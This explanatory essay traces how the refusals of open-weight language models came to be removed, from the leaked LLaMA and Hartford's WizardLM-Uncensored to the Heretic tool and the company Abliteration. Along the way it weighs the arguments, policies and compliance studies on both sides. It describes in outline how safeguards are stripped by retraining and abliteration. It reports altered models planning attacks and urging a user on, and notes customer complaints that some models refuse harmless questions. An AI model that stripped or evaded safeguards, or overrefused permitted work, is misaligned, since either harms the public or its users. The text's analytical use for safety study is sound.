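Meta introduced LLaMA in late February 2023 as a family of models for researchers, the largest with 65 billion parameters. CyberScoop reported that the company decided case by case who could have the weights. The smaller versions suited hobbyists best. In its paper, Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model ten times its size, on most standard tests and could run on a single graphics processor (quoted in Willison, 2023).

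On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for access to LLaMA, somebody posted a link to the model's files on 4chan, and copies spread through AI communities, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Someone asked Meta to add the link to LLaMA's official GitHub page. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reports that Meta said it would go on sharing its research.

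The cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish called releasing such models "a terrible idea" and predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company's vetting of applicants appeared to have been minimal (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They worried mostly about future misuse, finding it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting LLaMA (MediaPost, *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*). One press article cited in their letter described people using the leaked model to improve their Tinder matches (Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023). The experts in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak* worried instead that the letter might turn politicians against open-source AI.

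Despite the leak, researchers at Stanford University kept the weights of Alpaca, their instruction-following version of LLaMA, private while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. Many of the hobbyists who used LLaMA fit neither description, since they ignored Meta's terms but thought they were doing good.

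### Eric Hartford and WizardLM-Uncensored

The best known of these hobbyists was Eric Hartford, a software engineer whom Microsoft had laid off in 2022. Thompson (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* that ChatGPT dazzled Hartford, but its refusals on ethical grounds frustrated him. In May 2023 he published WizardLM-Uncensored, a version of WizardLM, itself a fine-tune of LLaMA. He had removed the refusals from WizardLM's training data and repeated the training on what remained. He released the model in sizes of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

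WizardLM learned most of its refusals from ChatGPT, whose answers its makers had used as training data. LLaMA itself had no such training. In one example from the data, a user pretending to be a spy asks for help hiding the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and ChatGPT declines to assist with espionage. Nobody had decided that WizardLM in particular should refuse this, so Hartford was not overruling a careful judgement by its makers about what was safe.

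He was not the first to do this. He adapted work that others had done on Vicuna, another fine-tune of LLaMA, and users in a Hugging Face discussion who complained of "lobotomized" models were directing one another to unfiltered alternatives. His models were also not fully uncensored. In a test by The New York Times, WizardLM-Uncensored refused to explain how to build a bomb, but it offered several ways of harming people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar requests.

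### Four arguments for removing refusals

In his May 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford conceded that it is "unarguably a good thing" for a popular chatbot that anyone can reach through a website to resist dangerous questions. He also agreed that spreading instructions for bombs or methamphetamine is not a worthy goal. He then gave four reasons for making uncensored models anyway.

Hartford argued that no single culture's values should bind everyone. He thought that ChatGPT reflected American popular culture, American law and a progressive political bias, and that every model trained on its answers inherited the same outlook. Because there are other countries, and factions within each, he believed that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all "deserve their model". Even if one correct set of values existed, he saw no reason why it should be OpenAI's.

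Later evidence supports his premise. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern*, summarizing an Associated Press story, describes a study that found that chatbots reflect speech restrictions even outside the countries that impose them. For example, they might not help a demonstrator in Brisbane make material protesting events in China or Saudi Arabia. The study could not determine why. Refusals that look partisan may also harm AI safety efforts. One participant in a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Public facing censorship is safety theater* worried that the public had come to see AI safety as automated political censorship, even though serious researchers were trying to prevent catastrophes.

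But disagreement about politics is a reason to have several models with different values, and most of those models could still refuse to help with a murder, as Democrats and Republicans presumably both want. Hartford's principle also has no stated limit, so it covers extremist interest groups too. Removing refusals does not make a model neutral. Hartford had tried to remove "biased" answers as well, and a reader of his post asked how he could recognise them without introducing a bias of his own. When a reporter asked two of Hartford's models why some races have lower IQs than others, one said there was some evidence for the claim and the other called such claims myths, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*.

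**Refusals block legitimate work.** A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*, yet many models refused to write such scenes. Hartford also defended erotic role-play, which is legal whether or not others approve, and curiosity. He argued that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one, and that the knowledge is not illegal.

The complaint was justified, as the spy example suggests. Even people who wanted safeguards ran into the same problem. Andreas Köpf, co-founder of Open Assistant, a chatbot that volunteers released in April 2023, told The New York Times that its safety system blocked answers to legitimate questions in early tests. His team responded by refining the system. The argument from fiction supports reducing refusals but not eliminating them, because a thriller can have a convincing poisoner without giving an accurate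 dose.

Curiosity is harder to accommodate, because a curious person and a would-be bomber can type the same question. Most people who ask are probably harmless, and refusing them is a real loss. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much a correct answer would help the rare person who means harm, which Hartford's post does not discuss.

Hartford argued that owners should control what runs on their own computers, and that a program on his machine should not decide whether to answer him. "I do not want it arguing with me," he wrote. He compared the model to a toaster that toasts when he wants and a knife that cuts what he wants.

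This is a strong argument for letting people alter a model at home. They use their own equipment, and if the model stays there, its effects on others depend on what they personally do with it. It is a much weaker argument for publishing the model. By putting the files on Hugging Face, Hartford gave them to strangers whose intentions he could not know, and the people those strangers might harm had no say. Many countries require a licence for cars, which are on his own list of comparisons, and for guns, which are added on the page for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored*, the largest of the three models. This weakens the reply he could make that shops sell knives to strangers all the time.

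Hartford also had a weaker claim to the model than to the computer. WizardLM-Uncensored contained LLaMA's weights, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. The page for the smallest version at first listed a licence that permits almost any use. An edit proposed on 11 May, *update license* (2023), changed the licence to "other".

**Hartford argued that people can add their own values only to a model without built-in ones.** He called this "composable alignment", where alignment means the values and limits that training gives a model. He wanted to publish a model that followed instructions but had no such limits, so that others could add their own. He later told 404 Media that he did not oppose alignment but thought it should be up to whoever provides a service. Catholic community services could then have one kind of AI and Planned Parenthood another.

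Some businesses wanted a model without guardrails. Jerry Meng, the founder of the companion app Kindroid, said that starting with one gives users the most freedom to define their companion's personality, according to an article reposted by Low (2024). Such a model isn't the only possible starting point, though, because developers can also retrain a model that already has values, just as Hartford's fellow hobbyists retrained models that refused. Starting without built-in values makes the work easier, but Hartford's models still refused some requests. Featherless' *WizardLM 7B V1.0 Uncensored*, an overview of a later version, acknowledges that no model can be "truly uncensored".

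The larger problem is that nobody has to add the second layer. A charity or a company running a public service will probably add it to protect its reputation, but a person using the model alone at home can skip it, as 404 Media's reporter did. If Hartford wanted to supply organisations that would add their own limits, he could have given them the files on request, as Zellers had done with Grover.

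### Responsibility and inevitability

Hartford responded to the danger of misuse by telling readers, at the end of the post, that they were responsible for whatever they did with the output, as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. The models' pages repeat the warning and add that publishing a model's output is the same as publishing it oneself.

Few of Hartford's critics would deny that users are responsible, but a publisher can share the blame for the same harm. Holding users to account is also difficult when the model runs on a private computer, because it is hard to find out what they did, as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out. It also does little to protect users who are a danger to themselves. When 404 Media's reporter asked Dolphin, one of Hartford's later models, about suicide, it gave a warning and a hotline number, but it described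 methods when the reporter insisted.

Hartford's better defence was that he had added little. "The information is already in the base model," he told 404 Media, meaning the model before it was trained to follow instructions. He was right about the information, since deleting refusals from the training data adds no facts about weapons or drugs. But a model that answers plain questions is far easier to use than one that only continues a text, and that convenience matters most to people without technical skill.

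He also thought nobody could prevent uncensored models. He compared them to the printing press and the car, and told The New York Times that people might have delayed those inventions by "another decade or two" but could not have stopped them. If a technology that changes as quickly as AI were dangerous, a decade's delay would be very valuable. The delay to uncensored models would probably have been much shorter, because others were already doing the same work.

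### Supporters, sponsors and critics

Many hobbyists welcomed the models. On 8 May a user posted a message titled *You're doing gods work son* (2023) on the smallest model's page, and a commenter on Hartford's blog said the models were helping with research. Some supporters mocked the idea of danger. One thread in a Hugging Face activity log is titled "This model killed my son and stole my car". A critical reader told Hartford that everyone knew he just wanted erotic role-play and that he should stop presenting his work as a matter of justice.

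More than 13,500 volunteers worked on Open Assistant, and they disagreed about moderation. Some of the project's leaders wanted it, while other people questioned whether the model should have any limits. One wrote in the project's chat room that the model ought to repeat a racial slur a thousand times if told to. Kilcher, who had made GPT-4chan the year before, was another of the project's founders. He expected some bad actors to misuse the chatbot but thought that "the pros outweigh the cons". In his view, writing fake news does no harm until someone distributes it, so the solution lay with platforms like Twitter and Facebook. The distinction is sensible, though Kilcher had himself distributed thousands of machine-written posts on 4chan.

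Hartford soon had sponsors. Chirper.ai paid for some of the computing behind a later version, according to the page for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*. On 30 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source AI developers. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), the firm's announcement, listed "removing censorship from LLM outputs" among the kinds of work that were advancing the field. Hartford, one of the recipients, told 404 Media that the firm had paid for all of Dolphin's computing power and had no control over the project beyond deciding whether he should thank it when he released the model. The firm also planned a dinner for the recipients, hoping it might lead to ideas for start-ups.

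Clark (2023), in *Import AI 339*, counted eight initial recipients and saw the programme as a move in a "culture war". Clark, who had spoken to Leahy on OpenAI's behalf in 2019, said one side favoured central control of AI and the other believed that spreading models widely was the safest course. The grant makes Hartford's later work less of a lone act. Hartford still chose what to publish, but an influential firm had looked at uncensored models, approved of them and removed the main practical obstacle, the cost of computing.

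Critics of uncensored models worried about hate speech, false information and descriptions of child abuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the concern "completely legitimate", but asked what solution would suit a society that values free speech. Abeba Birhane, who researches racism and sexism in training data, told 404 Media that outsiders can at least examine an open model, whereas OpenAI's models were probably worse and much harder to inspect.

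Hartford knew of the objections but had a low opinion of the people making them. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, he accused his human opponents of "shrill demagoguery" and asked GPT-4 to argue against him instead. GPT-4 raised the problem of extremist groups and called the comparison with a toaster flawed because AI can affect society at large. It also wrote a reply in his favour when he asked for one. Hartford found both sides valid but declared his own argument stronger "and, of course, correct". He told readers who opposed uncensored models outright that they were probably on the wrong blog. He had already released his models, whereas Leahy had published his reasons before acting and asked people to prove him wrong.

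A Hugging Face activity log shows a more formal objection, a report headed "Legal issue(s)" against the smallest model. The report drew 11 replies, but the model stayed up. Removing it by then might have achieved little. In April 2024 Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2, a successor to WizardLM, a few hours after releasing it because its researchers had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the files and posted them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

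## How removing refusals became a shared tool, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, hobbyists had to retrain a model to stop it refusing, and the computing cost enough that Hartford welcomed a sponsor. In 2024, researchers reported that refusal depends on a simple feature inside a language model, and hobbyists turned the finding into a technique called abliteration, as Orr recounts in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (2026). Abliteration needs far less computing than retraining, but it took some expertise until somebody wrote a program to automate it.

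### From specialists to a free program

That program is Heretic, which the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2025 and which anyone can download from GitHub. It automates abliteration, so its users need not understand the method. The American broadcaster NPR reports that Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do what once took a senior data scientist at a leading lab. Schwartz probably exaggerates the earlier difficulty, since Hartford was a laid-off engineer adapting other hobbyists' work, and Alice earns its money by testing models for weaknesses. But Financial Times reporters found Heretic as easy to use as Schwartz suggests. They removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*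 (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of their article.

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. In September the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) put the number at "more than 5,000". NCITE is a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that receives funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its lower figure is unlikely to mean a decline, since NCITE (2026) describes the total as steadily rising. Counts vary depending on how compressed copies and blends are treated. NCITE's researchers also found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose makers removed the guardrails in other ways.

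Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and downloaded them 13 million times. If his count is comparable with the one from Hugging Face, Heretic was used to make over half of all abliterated models. Each model was downloaded about 3,700 times on average, though the number of people may be smaller because one person can download the same files repeatedly. Most people who want an uncensored model don't need to run Heretic themselves because they can download a model that somebody else has made with it.

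Because of the program, altered versions of models also appear sooner after release. Weidmann said he removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, within 90 minutes of its release.

### Weidmann's reasons

Weidmann regards an AI model as a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine. He told NPR that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". The comparison is fair where a model only repeats what a search would find, and there the uplift is small. But a search company can remove results, keep records and respond to court orders, and nobody can do this for a model running on a private laptop. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's senior scientist, sees a further difference: some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes to build a bomb. Hunter worries most about how this affects people who have no other company.

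His second reason resembles Hartford's complaint about a single culture's values. Weidmann said that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate" in which he does not want to work. He was talking about the companies that keep their models' weights secret, and some of their paying customers agree with him. When Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about biology and computer security. Heretic doesn't help those customers directly, because it can't alter a model whose weights are secret. It works on open-weight models, which come from a larger and more varied group of developers, including American and Chinese ones. People who dislike one developer's limits can already choose another developer's model.

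Weidmann's third reason is that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the result "will lock in power structure forever". The worry has some basis, because a company that trains a model can always use it without the restrictions it imposes on customers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has made a related argument about computer security. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it released its GLM-5.3 model partly to challenge Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected users could have, and said that small security teams and open-source software developers should also get advanced defensive tools.

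But models give people power mostly through work they will do without being altered, such as writing software or analysing a market. Concern about concentrated power is therefore a better argument for publishing weights than for removing refusals. It supports removing refusals mainly in security research, where a defender may need to reproduce an attack and a cautious model may refuse to help. Schwartz worries about altered models but accepts that they are useful for this and for catching criminals, and Hunter says police could use them to simulate a terrorist attack.

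### More people able to act

By publishing Heretic, Weidmann let a great many people make the kind of decision Hartford had made when he published a model, a decision that affected many others. The formula for the unilateralist's curse shows why this matters. Suppose that publishing an altered version of some particular model would do more harm than good, and that one in a hundred of the people able to do it would wrongly think otherwise. If 50 specialists have the skill, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 40%. If an easy program raises the number to 1,000, the chance is above 99.99%, even though the error rate is still one in a hundred.

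Judgement may well get worse, too. Leahy had weeks to reconsider releasing his copy of GPT-2, but a job that takes ten minutes leaves little time for second thoughts. The formula also assumes good intentions, while a free program is just as available to people without them. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that stripping out safety features had once taken "a more informed and persistent actor". That requirement limited how many people could do it, though it didn't ensure that they meant well.

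Popular models would probably have lost their refusals without Heretic, perhaps within days instead of hours, because the method was public and hobbyists had already produced hundreds of abliterated models. Heretic may have a larger effect on obscure models that no specialist would have bothered with. Weidmann could argue that he made little difference, but this defence suits the program's users better. Any one of them could truthfully say that somebody else would have altered the same model, partly because Weidmann had made it so easy.

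### A company sells access

Abliteration, a company named after the technique, set up in Palo Alto, California, in 2025. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and launched a model based on GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. The company said the model would do "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" that others refuse. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A co-founder identified only as Devon argued that defenders must be able to imitate criminals if they are to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

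The speed of the launch shows how briefly a developer's precautions can delay the removal of a model's refusals. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the announcement). Going by that timetable, Abliteration was selling an altered version about three days after the weights came out. It was neither the first company to sell such a service nor the first to alter GLM-5.3, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026).

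Abliteration runs its altered models on its own computers and charges for access instead of offering the weights for download. It can therefore cut off a customer or close the service, a control that Hartford and Weidmann gave up. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. They seem to refuse little else. TechCrunch's reporters obtained code for stealing saved passwords and help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The company also advertises that it keeps no record of what customers type or receive, which must make misuse hard for it to detect.

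On 23 October Abliteration launched a cheaper model, this time an altered version of one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Earlier that week researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, and some businesses and governments had taken their sites offline for repairs. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, thought the company could hardly have picked a worse moment. The company said the model was for "product owners and defenders", but anyone hoping to exploit the flaws could buy the same access at the same price.

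Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market of firms offering jailbroken copies of well-known models. Abliteration has paying customers, so it is a poor example of a lone act by a hobbyist, and good intentions are harder to establish when a company profits from the decision. But Abliteration does show that a technique hobbyists developed and shared for free can become a product within about two years.

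### What the hosts allow

Heretic and the models made with it reach the public mainly through GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks, but permits source code that people could use to develop malicious software, because such code has "educational value" and benefits security researchers on balance. Such a rule hardly applies to Heretic, because GitHub's reasoning was about programs that attack computers and Heretic does not attack anything.

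Hugging Face has a more elaborate policy, which it revised in June 2023, a month after Hartford's first release. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it wanted to promote open, collaborative and responsible machine learning. The policy forbids some material absolutely, including anything sexual that involves minors. It also requires users to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The company may remove files or suspend accounts, and users can complain by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an outside record of the rules. Another clause lets the company act against content the policy doesn't list as prohibited, if advances in machine learning create new risks. ConductAtlas notes that this clause sets no criteria and promises no notice.

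Taken literally, the duty to reduce risk before uploading should concern anyone who publishes an abliterated model, because they have deliberately weakened the feature that would prevent it from producing pro-terrorist material on request. Yet thousands of these models remain on Hugging Face, many with names that advertise the alteration. Hugging Face has said that it weighs the tensions case by case, considering a model's origin, its developers' conduct and its use so far. That method suited GPT-4chan, a single notorious model with a known author, but it is less practical for thousands of models whose authors are often anonymous and whose use can't be traced after download. Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but most abliterated models are general-purpose assistants with no stated purpose beyond answering requests.

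Hugging Face has been inconsistent even where its policy is clearer. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how the company took down models that imitated the singing voice of Xi, China's president, but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Consent is one of the policy's core values, but in July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing models on the site would produce fake nude pictures without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

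Stricter enforcement might only move the files to other sites. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, announced that it would ban models of real people, after pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users had already begun organising on Discord to save the models, and that they uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if the large sites turn against abliterated models. A ban would still make altered models harder to find for casual users, whom Heretic and ready-made downloads helped most.

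### Demonstrations in Congress and the reach of the law

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives tried altered models at a closed-door session, described in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026). NCITE ran the session with the House Homeland Security Committee and concealed the models' names. In research NCITE gave reporters, its staff had asked two models to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, but the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in less than three seconds.

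The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September for a larger event, with seven laptops for visitors to try. One congressional aide got a plan for a terrorist attack from a model and then asked it, "Should I do this?", and the reply was, "Yes, you should." Don Bacon, whose Nebraska district includes the university, had never heard of abliterated models before that day.

Politicians learned from the sessions that these models exist and are easy to get. They learned much less about the danger, because they could see that a model answered but not whether its answer would work. Representative Gabe Evans said after the April session that the models had given answers on how to make a nuclear bomb. The main obstacle to building one is getting the material, which a fluent answer does not provide. Garbarino's example is more worrying because a kidnapper needs no rare materials, though much of what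 the model told Garbarino about finding a politician may already have been public.

The demonstrations have not yet led to a rule that would apply to Weidmann or his users. No federal policy requires developers to build safeguards into their models, according to Gizmodo, so removing them does not violate such a policy. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the largest American developers voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release, but it exempts all open-source models. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses an altered model to commit a crime, but NCITE warns that the police often can't find out about it.

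The European Union's AI Act goes further than American law by imposing duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that a person who modifies such a model normally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold covers companies that substantially retrain a model, but abliteration uses a minute fraction of the original computing power, so a hobbyist using Heretic falls far below it, however much the model's behaviour changes. The findings about fake nude pictures drew the attention of European and British regulators to Hugging Face, because they can identify and summon the company but not most of the people who upload to it.

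### What developers can do before release

If nobody can stop people from removing a model's guardrails after release, the developer's last chance to prevent harm is before it publishes the weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the WestPoint military academy, discusses the problem in terms of uplift, meaning the help a model gives a terrorist. The model's capabilities set the upper limit on that help, and its guardrails determine how much it actually offers. The article concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, in which case only the upper limit matters. It recommends that developers test how well a model resists abliteration before they release it, and that legal obligations also cover companies that run models for others. The second proposal would cover a business like Abliteration but not an individual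 working on a laptop.

Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its models' capabilities and will not publish one that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds adequate ways to reduce the danger. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta mentioned testing a copy with the refusals removed, though a developer that tests only the intact model may think it is unable to do something it is only refusing to do.

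On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published a test of that kind on GLM-5.3, a model from its competitor Z.ai. Its researchers abliterated the model and ran both versions through three public tests of refusal. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original scored about 90% on each test and the altered copy scored between 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems protect a service that Z.ai runs itself, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out and use abliteration to undo the training.

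Anthropic sells access to closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. Wright argues that the alarm over Chinese models is at least as much about competition as about safety. In July Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, published an open letter defending open weights, after reports that the Trump administration might ban the use of Chinese open models in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because people who run models themselves need chips. The commercial motives on both sides are a reason to want independent tests, but they do not change Anthropic's measurements, which anyone with the weights can repeat.

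Huang's letter also claimed that open models are easier to make safe because a broad community can inspect them for flaws. Outside inspection does find flaws, and researchers discovered the basis of abliteration by studying open-weight models. But nobody can recall the flawed copies to repair them.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, so that removing its refusals cannot reveal that knowledge. OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight GPT-OSS models in this way. Early research suggests that filtering out material on biological weapons reduces harmful answers, NPR reports. Ethayarajh doubts that filtering is a complete solution, because a model never trained on dangerous material may be "naive" and fail to detect malicious use. Filtering is also hard to apply to computer security, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much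 the same knowledge as finding one to attack.

Developers have less time to solve this than they had a year ago. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

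## What modified models do and who has used them

A model that no longer refuses unsafe requests may answer them without giving any uplift, and a person who gets uplift may never use it to harm anyone. Researchers have good figures for how often modified models answer such requests, but they know much less about uplift and have traced very few harms to a particular model.

### How often altered models answer

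Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for names and labels suggesting that someone had weakened a model's refusals, and found 8,608 matching repositories by 9 September 2025. Testing all of them would have taken too much computing power, so Sokhansanj tested 20, favouring the larger and newer models in each family, along with five models that still had their safety training. Each model was given the same 50 unsafe requests. On average, the altered models answered 80.0% of them at least in part, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. Altered models gave harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, more than three-quarters of the time, while unaltered models almost never did. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in all but one of 300 sampled answers.

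These rates measure how often the models complied, and some of the answers would have been harmless. Several requests, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, conflicted with Chinese regulations but would seem unsafe to few people elsewhere. The grading also did not test whether the models' instructions would work. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. Larger models generally know more, so a small model that complies just as often can be much less useful to a criminal.

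Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, studied the use of uncensored models in cybercrime. They collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face and trained a program to infer whether each was uncensored from its description and the models and data it came from. The program classified 11,598 as uncensored. Given 55 harmful requests, 84 of these models answered 69%, while 22 models with safeguards answered 23%. The researchers also compared altered models with their originals, which better shows the effect of the alteration. Abliterated models answered 68% of the requests, and their originals answered 13%.

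Lin and colleagues counted a reply as compliance if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, so they could miscount an unusually worded refusal. To guard against this, they had two other language models score the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Replies from uncensored models averaged above 4, while those from the other tested models averaged below 2.

The total of 11,598 is a poor measure of how many times someone decided to remove a model's refusals. About three-quarters of the models were compressed copies, and only 548 were abliterated. The total also includes models that never had refusals to remove, such as GPT-J, which Kilcher used for GPT-4chan. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an unmodified release from the French company Mistral.

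### From an answer to uplift

A 2026 test of a popular abliterated model found only modest damage from removing its refusals. The model, which had about 216,000 downloads, was a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its score on a broad multiple-choice exam, covering subjects from history to medicine, fell from 84.4% to 83.8%, a difference that may be due to chance. Its score fell more on a test where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, from 40% to 35% by one method of marking and from 58% to 51% by another.

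The model's publisher calls it a crude proof of concept, so more careful work might do less damage. Multiple-choice questions also poorly measure how well a model helps with long practical tasks. But Anthropic likewise found no significant loss of ability when it abliterated the much stronger GLM-5.3.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, has come closer to measuring uplift. In a pilot study published in July 2026, it asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 answers. For a baseline, it used a program to run equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. By this standard, about a third of the answers gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear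 or explosive weapons that went beyond what is publicly available.

Only two of the 27 models in the study had lost their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If each model received about the same number of requests, these two gave fewer than 200 answers. More than 800 answers gave real help, so most of that help came from models that still had their safety training. Compliance across all the models rose from 17% to 42% when a request cited research as its purpose instead of an intention to do harm, so some people who want a dangerous answer can evidently get one by lying about their purpose.

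The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had listed, and each request was a single question. A user who asked follow-up questions might get more. The study compared texts and did not test whether people could act on them. An amateur may lack the materials, skill or nerve to carry out an answer, even if it contains more than a web search would find. A controlled trial with people would be better evidence.

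Tech Against Terrorism replies that people who think about uplift this way assume it comes from one decisive piece of information. In its view, a model can also help someone who is radicalising alone by correcting small mistakes, settling doubts and taking the plan seriously over a long conversation. Hunter shares this fear about abliterated models that encourage a user. The concern is plausible, especially for isolated people, but testing a model with single questions cannot show how often this happens.

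### A few accounts supply most of the downloads

The repositories that Sokhansanj found came from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts, but five of those accounts received 60.6% of the roughly 43 million recorded downloads, and twenty received 85.8%. The paper's abstract gives the 60% figure for the top 5% of providers, but the detailed results show that it refers to five accounts. The busiest account hosted 1,593 repositories and received more than a fifth of all downloads.

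Several of the largest accounts mainly convert other people's models, compressing and repackaging them to run on home computers. How far an altered model spreads therefore often depends on two people. One removes the refusals and publishes the result, perhaps to a handful of enthusiasts, and the other makes a convenient version and offers it to a large following. Anyone can remove refusals with Heretic, but few people have a large enough following to spread the result widely.

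Many people can therefore publish modified models, but most of them have little effect on what the public downloads. Their decisions are not fully independent either, since one distributor's habits can determine which of hundreds of altered models become popular. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade publishers to be more careful, because they could focus on a few dozen people rather than all 1,303. Sokhansanj thinks this concentration could also let the community regulate itself.

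It is less certain that persuading the largest distributors would reduce the supply for long. After TheBloke, an account that once supplied many of the most popular compressed models, became much less active, others carried on the work. The smaller accounts still had about 17 million downloads between them. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five hosting sites other than Hugging Face.

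### Why nobody can count the users

Forty-three million downloads is less than it sounds, since a single ordinary Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters had 38.4 million at the time. A person who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each session, so one user can account for dozens of downloads. But a company can also download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face had no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

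Even a perfect count of downloaders would not show how they used the models. A model on a private computer needs no internet connection and sends nothing back to its developer, to Hugging Face or to the person who removed its refusals, so there is no central record that a researcher could sample or a court could demand. Police may find saved conversations on a suspect's computer, but only after they have identified the suspect.

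### What people appear to use them for

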